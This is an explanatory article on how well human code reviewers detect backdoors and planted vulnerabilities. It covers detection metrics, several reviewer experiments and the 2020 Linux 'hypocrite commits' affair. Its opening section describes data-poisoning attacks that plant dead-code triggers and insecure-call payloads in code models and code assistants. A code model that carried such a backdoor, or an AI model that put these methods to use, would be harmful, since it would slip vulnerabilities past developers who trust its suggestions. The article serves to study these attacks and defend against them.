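# Measuring whether human reviewers notice backdoors and hidden vulnerabilities in code

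## Backdoored code and how its visibility to people is measured

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a program or machine-learning model to appear only under a chosen condition. Otherwise the program or model works as its users expect, so ordinary use rarely exposes the backdoor. Software developers can encounter backdoors in the code they review and in the AI models that write, describe and search code for them. Researchers who build such attacks often call them "stealthy". Some have tested this claim by asking students or professional developers to inspect code and counting what they caught. How informative such a count is depends on what the participants had to notice and how the researchers scored them.

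### A harmless example

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) describes a hypothetical attack on a model that writes short descriptions of functions. The attacker wants some descriptions to begin with "This method is thread safe", which means that several parts of a program can safely run the function at the same time. The claim would appear only when the function contains a piece of dead code, which either never runs or runs without changing anything.

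The dead code is the trigger, the input feature that switches the backdoor on. The unwarranted sentence is the payload, the output the backdoor produces. In other attacks, the payload is an insecure function call.

The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because code models learn from public repositories, where anyone can put files. In this method, called data poisoning, the attacker publishes functions that contain the dead code, each with a description that opens with the false sentence. A model that trains on enough of these functions learns to connect the dead code with the false sentence. In the notation of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, an operation t adds the trigger to a function x, and an operation r changes its correct description y. The attack works on that function if the trained model F gives F(t(x)) = r(y). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which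 the attack works.

That rate is measured without human readers, so it can be high even when the trigger is obvious. Dead-code triggers succeed close to 100% of the time, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) criticises them as easy to detect.

Researchers use "stealthy" to mean different things. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses it for a backdoor that leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, which an owner can check without reading any training data. Yang and colleagues mean that the poisoned examples are difficult to detect. In *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) define stealthiness as how perceptible a trigger is to "human and automated detection schemes", which combines two very different observers. An attack can be stealthy in one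 of these senses but not the others, so a claim of stealth means little without a named observer and task.

### What a code reviewer does

Developers do much of their critical reading of other people's code in code review. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) describes the usual workflow. A contributor submits a patch through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project. Reviewers read the diff (a display of the changed lines), comment, and vote to approve or reject. The contributor revises, and the cycle repeats until the code is good enough or the project discards it. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers also read the issue behind the change and check whether tests cover the change.

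Security is only one part of code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a finding from Microsoft that just 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to potential defects of any kind, though this does not measure how many defects the reviewers overlooked. Code review is also routine. About 88% of the professionals in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), an experiment on how reviewers judge code and its author, reviewed code at least a few times a week. Participants who are asked only to find a planted flaw are doing a task that only partly resembles this job.

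### Triggers, payloads and hidden logic

A person who audits training data looks for triggers, which are usually harmless in themselves. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* that the trigger does not contain the vulnerability. Running the code does not help much, because poisoned code keeps its original function and so passes its tests, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a line or a variable name looks out of place. An auditor who also sees the label has a second clue. Yang and colleagues chose "Load data" as the function name their poisoned models should predict, and a list-sorting function with that name is suspect whatever its variables look like. If the auditor finds the poisoned examples, the model's developers can remove them, or discard the whole dataset, before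 training.

A developer using a poisoned coding assistant normally sees none of this, only the payload, such as a call to an unsafe function where a clean model would have suggested a safe one. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) built such attacks in *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*. The trigger can be ordinary code the developer writes, such as any function that renders a web page, so there may be nothing unusual about it to notice. To catch the attack, the developer has to know that the suggested call is unsafe, which takes security knowledge more than the ability to spot odd style.

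One attack by Aghakhani and colleagues leaves part of the payload out of the poisoned training files, yet the model can still produce the complete insecure line. This gives a data auditor less to find, but the developer can still see the whole line in the suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues leave open whether developers notice it, because they assume a victim who trusts suggestions "with little vetting". They cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which participants with a coding assistant produced more vulnerabilities than participants without one. That result gives the assumption some support, but it doesn't measure how people vet a poisoned suggestion.

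When a reviewer searches a source file for hidden logic, the harmful behaviour is written in the file itself, and no model has to learn it from poisoned examples. The file may be an ordinary program or the code that defines a neural network. Hussain and colleagues likewise separate data poisoning from attacks that directly alter a model's weights or architecture. The evidence may be a line that should not be there, or a missing check, in which case the proof is in a file that the patch did not change. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test cases of both kinds from real security fixes. In one set, the patch visibly removes a protection. In another, it repairs most of a flaw but omits one necessary check, so the reviewer must realise that something is missing.

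Results from one of these tasks do not generalize well to the others. Finding that people overlook odd variable names in a training set does not show whether the same people would accept an unsafe function call or overlook a missing permission check.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer labels 100 snippets as poisoned or clean, and 25 of them are poisoned, the mix that Sun and colleagues used. True positives (TP) are poisoned snippets the reviewer flags, and false negatives (FN) are poisoned snippets the reviewer misses. False positives (FP) are clean snippets the reviewer flags, and true negatives (TN) are clean snippets the reviewer doesn't flag.

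| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Detection rate (recall, hit rate) | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) |
| Sensitivity index d′ | z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate) |

Three invented reviewers show how the measures behave.

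| | Flags everything | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned snippets flagged, of 25 | 25 | 20 | 13 |
| Clean snippets flagged, of 75 | 75 | 15 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| False discovery rate | 75% | 43% | 24% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| d′ | undefined | 1.68 | 1.66 |

A detection rate is close to meaningless without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything detects every poisoned item. F1 only partly corrects for this. With this mix, flagging everything still gives an F1 of 0.40, so a score of about 0.4 is no evidence of skill. Precision and F1 also change with prevalence, the share of items that are poisoned, even when the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

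Reviewer A looks far better on detection rate and reviewer B on precision, but their d′ values are almost equal. d′ comes from signal detection theory, which treats each snippet as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags it if the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Poisoned snippets produce more suspicion on average than clean ones, but the two ranges overlap considerably. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of snippet, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and it does not depend on the threshold.

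A separate measure, c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], gives the threshold. A positive value means reluctance to flag, and c is 0 for A and 0.78 for B. So B can tell poisoned code from clean about as well as A but needs stronger evidence before flagging code.

In a perception study by Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 71% of participants reported noticing something unusual when an unexpected object appeared on a screen, and 7.2% did when none appeared. These rates give c = 0.45 and, by the same formulas, a d′ of about 2.0. The measures can't be calculated from rates of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so Nartker and colleagues add 0.5 to each of the four counts. This correction is imperfect for small samples. For the reviewer who flags everything, it gives a d′ of −0.41, purely because 25 and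 75 are unequal.

Yang and colleagues score automated detectors by a "detection success rate", which they define as the share of removed examples that were poisoned. This is precision, and it equals the detection rate (the share of poisoned examples that were removed) only if the detector removes exactly as many examples as the attacker poisoned. If the detector removes 1.5 times as many, the formula cannot give more than 67%, yet they report values above 99% for that setting. Presumably those figures use the number of poisoned examples as the denominator.

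### Acceptance, time and agreement

In experiments with no labelling task, such as those where professional developers write a program with a poisoned assistant, the natural score is the acceptance rate. This is the share of participants whose final code still contains the insecure suggestion, so a higher rate is worse. The measure has the same flaw as the detection rate, since a developer who rejects every suggestion, good or bad, gets a perfect score. The term also has an unrelated use in productivity research. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes work that uses the acceptance rate of an assistant's suggestions as a proxy for how productive developers feel.

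Finishing time is how long participants take before they declare the search complete. Yang and colleagues report it alongside detection rates, and it is hard to interpret without them. A long search may mean that the triggers were well hidden or that the participant was conscientious, and a short one may mean that the triggers were obvious or that the participant gave up.

Fleiss' kappa measures whether several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

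κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. For two labels, it is the sum of the squared proportions. Sun and colleagues call a kappa of 0.70 good, 0.41 moderate, 0.22 fair and 0.18 poor.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose three raters judge 100 snippets and raise 15 flags in total, each on a different snippet. Pairs of raters agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. Raters can also agree closely and still be wrong if the same disguise fools all of them.

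### Missing a flaw, tolerating it, and suspecting without finding it

Reviewers sometimes let insecure code through even though they have noticed the problem. *Following Dragons* (2026) cites evidence that projects sometimes merge patches with security concerns still outstanding. A reviewer may think the risk is small or that it is somebody else's job. An acceptance rate doesn't separate reviewers who noticed the problem, who might need a stricter policy, from those who missed it, who might need better training or tools.

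Research on phishing offers a way to separate what people think from what they do. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) gave participants 40 emails, some malicious and some genuine, and asked whether each one seemed malicious and whether they would keep it, bin it or look into it further. A code study can likewise ask participants what they thought of a line and check whether they kept it.

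Asking people whether they noticed anything has its own bias, because cautious people tend to say no. In the first experiment by Nartker and colleagues, a red line flashed up while participants were judging the arms of a cross, and 28.6% then said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those people had to say which side the line had been on, 63.6% got it right, against 50% for guessing, so as a group they had seen more than they reported. The percentages will not carry over to code review, because reading a page of code is very different from seeing a shape on a screen for a fifth of a second.

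The opposite problem is a reviewer who rejects the code for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues, who tested automated reviewers, score the verdict and the diagnosis separately. The verdict is whether the reviewer blocked the patch, and the diagnosis is whether it identified the actual vulnerability and supported that with evidence from the code. On twelve real vulnerabilities, their own tool and a commercial one, CodeRabbit, each blocked ten patches. Their tool gave a correct, supported diagnosis for all ten, and CodeRabbit did so for four. The comparison favors their tool because it had originally found those twelve vulnerabilities, but that doesn't explain CodeRabbit's gap between ten blocked patches and four correct, supported diagnoses.

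The same scoring would work for people. A reviewer who rejects a backdoored file because it "feels off", or because of an unrelated bug, reaches the correct verdict without finding the backdoor, and a maintainer who fixes only what the reviewer complained about will ship the vulnerability. Rating scales make it even harder to tell whether a reviewer noticed a real flaw. Participants in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* rated the security of code from very poor to excellent, and a low rating may come from a real flaw or from a dislike of the author's style.

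## Code review experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Knowing how well people spot ordinary vulnerabilities helps in judging how well they spot backdoors. To measure this, researchers have given developers code with known vulnerabilities, with no poisoned model involved, and counted how many they report. The counts vary widely with the kind of vulnerability and with whether anyone has mentioned security.

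### Hired reviewers and a web application

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, and cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user didn't intend. The researchers counted how many real vulnerabilities and how many false ones each developer reported.

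None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their higher counts may be due as much to a greater willingness to flag code as to skill at spotting vulnerabilities.

### Two flaws with the same cause

Edmundson's reviewers knew they were looking for security problems, but most code reviewers aren't told to look for them. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers perform without that instruction. The researchers recruited volunteers online, told them only that the study was about improving code review, and ended up with 146 usable participants, most of them working developers.

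Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations, in an interface that imitated Gerrit, a popular review tool. Participants received one of two versions at random, each of which failed to validate some input. The version that 80 people received inserted an employee ID directly into a database query, a textbook SQL injection vulnerability. The version that 66 people received accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which Braz and colleagues used to check that participants were making an effort.

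Two of the researchers scored each review by reading the participant's comments and deciding whether any comment identified the vulnerability. They then compared their decision with the participant's own account, which they collected after revealing the flaw.

In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity, so the detection rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who found the flaw divided by the number who missed it. They were 52/28 for the SQL injection and 14/52 for the unchecked quantity, a ratio of 6.9.

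Familiarity is more likely to explain the gap than lack of effort. Most participants who caught the SQL injection said that it was a common and easily noticed vulnerability, or that they had met it before. No example of an unchecked quantity is as famous, although checking the input is much the same remedy for both. The group with the unchecked quantity didn't seem to try less hard, since it found the ordinary bug slightly more often than the other group did (56% against 49%, a difference that chance could easily produce).

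Braz and colleagues then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 now found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked quantity. Eight participants who missed the quantity flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The warning seems to have helped, but nobody reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some of the 20 new detections may have come from rereading the code.

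### The effect of asking for a security review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up experiment by largely the same team, avoids that problem by comparing separate groups of reviewers who each saw the code once. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that handled website registration. The code had two flaws. When a database query failed, the code wrote it to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hashing algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

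The researchers asked all participants to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group got no further guidance. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instruction and a checklist. Scoring was similar to 2021. The researchers classified the comments and any checklist answers, then compared the results with what participants said after learning about the flaws.

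| Guidance | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to think about security raised detection of each flaw by about 40 percentage points. None of the 33 reviewers who weren't asked found both flaws.

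This is the best causal evidence in the baseline studies, because the instruction was randomly assigned. If participants had chosen whether to do a "security review", those who chose it would probably have known more about security, and a higher detection rate might have reflected that knowledge. Random assignment tends to balance knowledge, care and experience across the groups, so a gap this large is hard to explain by anything other than the instruction.

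Dropouts can undo some of that protection. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish, and Braz and colleagues excluded another 15 after checking for careless participation. If the security instruction drove away people who felt unsure about security, the results of that group would look better than they should. Reassuringly, the researchers found no significant differences in experience or practice between the final groups. Selective quitting would also have to be extreme to produce the whole gap.

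The headline result, that instructed reviewers were "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, is again an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the three instructed groups made 54% of the possible detections and the uninstructed group made 12%, so the instructed groups' detection rate was about four and a half times as high. Pooling the flaws also obscures how imprecise the estimate is for the logged password. Only one uninstructed reviewer found that flaw, and that reviewer worked at a bank that sent out warnings about logging sensitive data. If the group had included one more such person, the odds ratio for that flaw would have halved.

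Everyone reviewed code with the same two flaws, and the score covered only those flaws, so there is no false-alarm rate to show whether the instruction made reviewers more accurate or only more suspicious. Indiscriminate suspicion is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since a reviewer had to identify the particular flaw to score a hit. But Edmundson's finding that real and false reports rise together is a reason to expect more false alarms too, and a team that adopts security reviews would have to spend time on them.

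The participants' explanations suggest that the instruction helped reviewers focus on security but didn't make up for gaps in their knowledge. Nine of the uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password said they had been concentrating on something other than security, compared with one of those who had received only the security instruction. Seven of the instructed reviewers who missed the use of MD5, a broken hash algorithm, blamed their own lack of knowledge or experience.

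### Checklists

Braz and colleagues made the longer checklist by cutting one from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, from 78 items to 22. They kept the two items that pointed towards the planted flaws. The shorter checklist had seven items, all relevant to the code under review. This test favoured the checklists, because nobody in a real review can write a checklist around a flaw they have not yet found.

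Even so, neither list produced a significant improvement over the instruction alone, though this does not show that checklists have no effect. The estimate for the tailored list's effect on detecting the use of MD5 is compatible with anything from less than half to about four times the odds of detection with the instruction alone. The experiment also had no group that received a checklist without the security instruction, and a checklist alone might well help by prompting reviewers to think about security.

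Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 thought it had helped them, and ten said they could have found the flaws without it. Some said a checklist item had prompted them to go back to the logging code. Others ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. One reviewer who missed the MD5 problem had considered the algorithm and judged it a good choice. Asking such a reviewer whether the code uses strong cryptography doesn't help, because they already believe it does.

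### Experience

Years of experience are a weak predictor of whether a reviewer will notice a vulnerability. Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, neither years of professional development nor years of Java programming had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for other factors. How often participants reviewed code did have a significant effect, as did whether they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

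The second habit was again associated with finding the logged password in 2022, though not with finding MD5 in the same kind of analysis. The 2022 result deserves some suspicion because participants described their security habits after the researchers had revealed both flaws and asked whether they had found them. Somebody who has just missed a leaked password may give a humbler answer about how carefully they think about security. In 2021 the researchers asked about habits before even warning participants that there was a flaw, so the answers are less likely to reflect how well the person had just done.

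In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to find the logged password, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find it. A reviewer who notices something odd will naturally stay longer to investigate, so this result doesn't show that forcing people to review slowly would help them find the flaw.

### Looking at a flaw without recognising it

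A reviewer can miss a vulnerability because they never read the line, or because they read it and saw nothing wrong. Eye-tracking studies can partly separate these explanations. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, gave 21 programmers, mostly students, up to two hours to find as many as eight real memory bugs in three large open-source projects. The participants had a bug report describing the symptoms and could ask a chatbot for help, but they had to find the cause by reading the code without running it.

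Even the participants who failed to find a bug had looked at the faulty line. Those who succeeded spent more time on it or came back to it. The task was easier than ordinary review in one respect, because participants knew from the bug report that something was wrong. Reviewers can therefore miss a bug even if they read every line.

The distinction matters for AI-written code, which companies often require somebody to check. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. Labels marked some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, but people had written all of the code. The same passage carried a label for some participants but not others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label rather than the code's quality.

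Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short passages. Participants' eyes did not move across the code in smaller steps, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Several participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the code labelled as AI-generated more carefully, but the recordings show only that they spent more time on it.

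It is unknown whether the extra time would catch more flaws, because Khojah and colleagues did not score detection. They planted faults in the files to make the review realistic, but told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The faults also came from the researchers, and an AI model's mistakes may look different. The interviews suggest that labelling code as AI-generated may not help all reviewers equally. Some participants distrusted the logic of AI-generated code and checked it closely, while others expected fewer logical errors from an AI than from a person and concentrated on style and consistency.

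Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-generated. Focusing on the tests would be a poor defence against a backdoor, because poisoned code usually passes them.

### Accidental flaws as stand-ins for deliberate ones

The vulnerabilities planted in the two Braz experiments imitate honest mistakes and are based on examples from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It is unclear how well the results apply to flaws deliberately written to survive review.

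The planted vulnerabilities closely resemble some attacks. If a poisoned coding assistant suggests MD5 for storing passwords, the developer sees much the same evidence as the reviewers did in 2022 and needs the same knowledge to object, because the code looks the same whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental. An attacker who submits code directly also has a good reason to copy a common mistake, because anyone who catches it will probably assume incompetence before malice.

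The main difference is that an attacker, unlike a developer who makes a mistake, can choose a flaw that reviewers are likely to overlook. The 2021 experiment gives some idea of how much that choice matters, since the detection rate was 65% for the SQL injection and 21% for another flaw with the same underlying cause. An attacker could also split the evidence across files, whereas Braz and colleagues made sure that the visible code was enough to find and understand each flaw.

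Researchers choose which flaws to plant differently than an attacker would. For the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues wanted well-known flaws that a checklist could help people find. Two security engineers confirmed that they could spot both flaws, and the team used 13 trial runs to help check that the task was neither too easy nor too hard. These choices are sensible for comparing instructions, because researchers can't tell whether an instruction helps if nobody finds the flaw. But they probably also make the detection rates higher than they would be if an attacker had picked the flaws.

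Researchers can avoid choosing the vulnerabilities themselves by using mistakes that developers make on their own. Abrokwa, Mazurek and colleagues studied 14 teams in an undergraduate security contest who wrote programs and then searched one another's code for vulnerabilities. Everyone in such a contest knows to look for vulnerabilities, so it can't provide a baseline for unsuspecting reviewers.

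Some deliberate flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. A backdoor that waits for a trigger needs code to recognise it, and that code may have no innocent purpose. An accidental flaw such as a missing check on a quantity leaves no suspicious line to notice. A reviewer who asks why each line exists might therefore find a clumsy backdoor more easily than an ordinary oversight. Detection rates for accidental vulnerabilities probably overstate how often reviewers would notice a well-chosen insecure line, but they can't serve as an upper limit for every kind of backdoor.

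It is also unclear how much a security instruction would help reviewers find deliberate flaws. Almost nobody noticed the logged password unprompted, but nearly half did when asked to think about security. Most developers would recognise a password in a log as a problem once they paid attention to it. In contrast, most people who had missed the unchecked quantity missed it again after a direct warning. An instruction should help most with a deliberate flaw that relies on reviewers attending to something else. It may help much less if the flaw looks correct even to somebody studying the line.

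## The flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers in 2020

The participants in these experiments all knew they were in a study. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested reviewers who didn't, by sending flawed patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Each maintainer decides which changes go into one part of the kernel. Anyone can email them a patch, and they review it largely by hand.

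Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, call such patches "hypocrite commits", because each one appears to fix a minor problem while creating a serious one. (A commit is a change recorded in a project's repository.)

### Two accounts of the same patches

Wu and Lu describe three patches of fewer than five lines each. They designed each one to create a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Their safety plan relied on the delay between a maintainer's approval and the merge. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would reveal the bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They report that maintainers agreed to this in all three cases and that no flawed patch became a commit.

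That reads as though maintainers had approved all three patches, but the account of the experiment doesn't say how many approvals there were.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers, investigated in 2021 and reached a different conclusion. The board traced five patches that the researchers had sent under two false names (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

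| Sent (UTC) | First reply | Flawed? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August | None | Incomplete | The maintainer ignored it. The researchers say it was a genuine fix outside the study. |
| 9 August | 7 hours | Yes | Maintainers rejected it. |
| 21 August, 03:12 | 7 days | No | The maintainer accepted it. |
| 21 August, 03:44 | 4.5 hours | Yes | A reviewer saw the error and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored. |
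| 21 August, 07:05 | 6 days | Yes | The maintainer saw the error, and the sender apologised. |

On this account, maintainers caught all three flawed patches themselves. Wu and Lu had meant the accepted patch to be flawed too, but they misunderstood how that part of the kernel works and wrote a valid change. They learned this when they asked about the patch after the maintainer had accepted it. Mason and colleagues could not explain why the paper still presented it as incorrect.

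The Board's version is the more credible one, even though the Board was judging its own community and its conclusion that patch review "worked as intended" is convenient. The exchanges took place on public mailing lists, where anyone can check them. The University of Minnesota also accepts the Board's account, apart from a missing email address, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), which counts four patches in the study, one of them valid.

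The accepted patch also casts doubt on the safety plan. Wu and Lu had expected to step in before a merge, but this patch reached a kernel repository. If it had contained the intended bug, the bug might have reached the repository too, at least until they reported it.

### Where the catch rates come from

The paper's most striking number is that Linux maintainers catch only about 19% of use-after-free vulnerabilities in the hardest type of code to review. This figure doesn't come from the experiment. Wu and Lu calculated it from bugs that other people had introduced, apparently by accident, between January 2015 and August 2020. Their formula is

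catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

where N_C is the number of vulnerabilities that maintainers caught in review, and N_E is the number that got into the kernel and came to light later. The result was 56.6% for their baseline and between 19.4% and 42.0% for four types of code that are harder to analyse. A fifth type had only nine cases, of which maintainers caught five.

The formula is the same as for a detection rate, but the data contain no known "hypocrite commits", so they can't show how often maintainers catch deliberate flaws. Wu and Lu nevertheless conclude that hypocrite commits in the 19% category are the hardest to catch.

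They also call the rates upper bounds, because N_E omits vulnerabilities that evaded review and are still undiscovered. That would be right if N_C were complete. But a maintainer can reject a bad patch without naming the vulnerability, or raise the problem in private, and a search for blocked vulnerabilities would probably miss these cases. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. The study also reports no false-alarm rate.

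Wu and Lu also measure the number of days between a bug's introduction and its repair. Bugs in the harder types of code tended to survive longer. This is weak evidence about review, because a bug can also survive when few people run or read that part of the kernel after the merge.

### Why three patches support no rate

Catching three flawed patches out of three gives a detection rate of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 100%. If maintainers normally caught only half of such patches, they would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering research, also objects that three submissions are too few for meaningful statistics, and he suspects a convenience sample. The patches were not a random sample of possible attacks, because Wu and Lu picked three from about 200 candidate places in the kernel that they thought would be hard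 to review.

The three results may not be independent. While reviewing the patch of 9 August, developers worked out that one of the sender's names was false. Wu and Lu used that name again for the last patch, on 21 August, so its reviewer may have been suspicious before reading any code.

A larger experiment would measure the detection rate more precisely, but it would need roughly 100 flawed patches to estimate a rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points. Sending that many to unsuspecting maintainers would take a great deal of their time, and they would probably notice the pattern long before the end.

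### What a field test can show

Even these few patches show how much maintainers rely on knowledge from outside the patch, which a laboratory study would probably miss. The patch of 9 August copied an earlier bad submission that was notorious enough to have inspired a conference talk. Wu and Lu had expected maintainers to trust its citation of an automated bug-finding tool, but the maintainers quickly rejected the patch. The maintainer who eventually looked at the patch of 4 August ignored it because developers already knew that the name on it was false. Participants in a laboratory usually review unfamiliar code from a stranger, so they can't use the project's history or the sender's reputation.

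A field test also captures ordinary working conditions. Two of the patches waited about a week for a reply, and nobody had prompted the reviewers to expect an attack. When Wu and Lu reported their findings to the Linux community, it replied that it relies on trust and would not assume that some contributors are malicious. Researchers running a laboratory study can avoid mentioning security, but participants still know that someone will assess their work.

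The kernel study allowed less control than a laboratory experiment, in which many people review the same code and researchers can change one thing at a time. Each kernel patch went to different people at a different time, so nobody can tell whether the code, the reviewer or the sender's name decided the outcome.

### The dispute over consent

In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explain that they did not ask for permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches. The worry is justified, given how much a simple security instruction raised detection in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues.

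René Mayrhofer, one of the first researchers to complain about the study, argued that outsiders should decide in exactly this situation. In the reader comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), he wrote that research on people needs their informed consent. He allowed rare exceptions when consent would defeat a study of overriding public interest, but only if an independent committee oversees the study closely.

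Wu and Lu sent the patches without review by their university's institutional review board, which examines research on human subjects. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) admit that they didn't apply to the board at first because they did not think they were doing human research. They applied after people who had seen the abstract of their paper on the experiment told them to. The board agreed that it was not human research and issued an exemption, apparently in December 2020, about four months after the experiment and after a leading security conference had accepted the paper.

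The researchers argued that they studied a process rather than individuals and collected no personal information. This is hard to accept, because the process consists largely of people reading code and deciding what to do with it. The university's board took a narrow view of human research when it exempted the study, and the exemption doesn't settle whether the maintainers should have had a say.

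The burden on maintainers is less controversial. Wu and Lu conceded that they had wasted maintainers' time, but said they had kept the patches short and chosen real minor bugs that they ultimately helped to fix. Mason and colleagues describe one maintainer who took the sender for a beginner and tried to teach them how to correct the patch. They call reviewers' time the community's scarcest resource. They also object to the false names, because kernel contributors must agree to a legal statement about the work they submit.

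Some critics feared harm to users as well. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference, Linderud, Torres-Arias, Mayrhofer and Sarah Jamie Lewis warned that automated systems might copy a flawed commit into other versions of the kernel without copying its later fix. This didn't happen, because none of the flawed patches entered the kernel. The signatories couldn't have known that, since the researchers had not yet disclosed which patches they had sent.

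Others thought the outrage was excessive. One LWN commenter compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff, which the commenter considered annoying but far less serious than medical experiments. Another replied that someone senior approves a phishing test, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow it. A few senior kernel developers could perhaps have approved Wu and Lu's test and kept it secret, but it isn't obvious that they could have consented for everyone else, because many maintainers are volunteers with no employer in common.

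### The ban and the withdrawal

The kernel community's strongest reaction came eight months after the experiment, in response to different patches. LWN reported that Pakki submitted a patch on 6 April 2021 and that other developers questioned and rejected it within two days. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, accused the group of playing with the review process again and said that the kernel should reject all submissions from the university. The next day he began proposing to remove the university's earlier commits.

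The university says the accusation was understandable but wrong, because the April patches were poor but honest work from another project. Machek (2021), a kernel developer replying to the Board's report, agreed that there had been deception in 2020 but none in 2021. He pointed out that a message from 29 April still described commits from the university as bad-faith tests, and asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology too.

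Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April. Four reviewers' scores had put it in the top 5% of submissions, according to a statement from the conference, IEEE S&P, quoted in Corbet's *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (2021). The organisers announced an ethics review board for the following year and said they would set out clearer expectations for research on human subjects.

In December 2020 Wu and Lu apologised for a misleading abstract but defended the experiment as safe and valuable. In the open letter of April 2021, they and Pakki called the method inappropriate and apologised for making the community a subject of research without its knowledge or permission. They still maintained that the experiment had put no vulnerabilities into the kernel, which the Board's findings support. They also said that, as far as they could tell, 190 other patches the community was reverting and re-evaluating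 had been correct when they submitted them.

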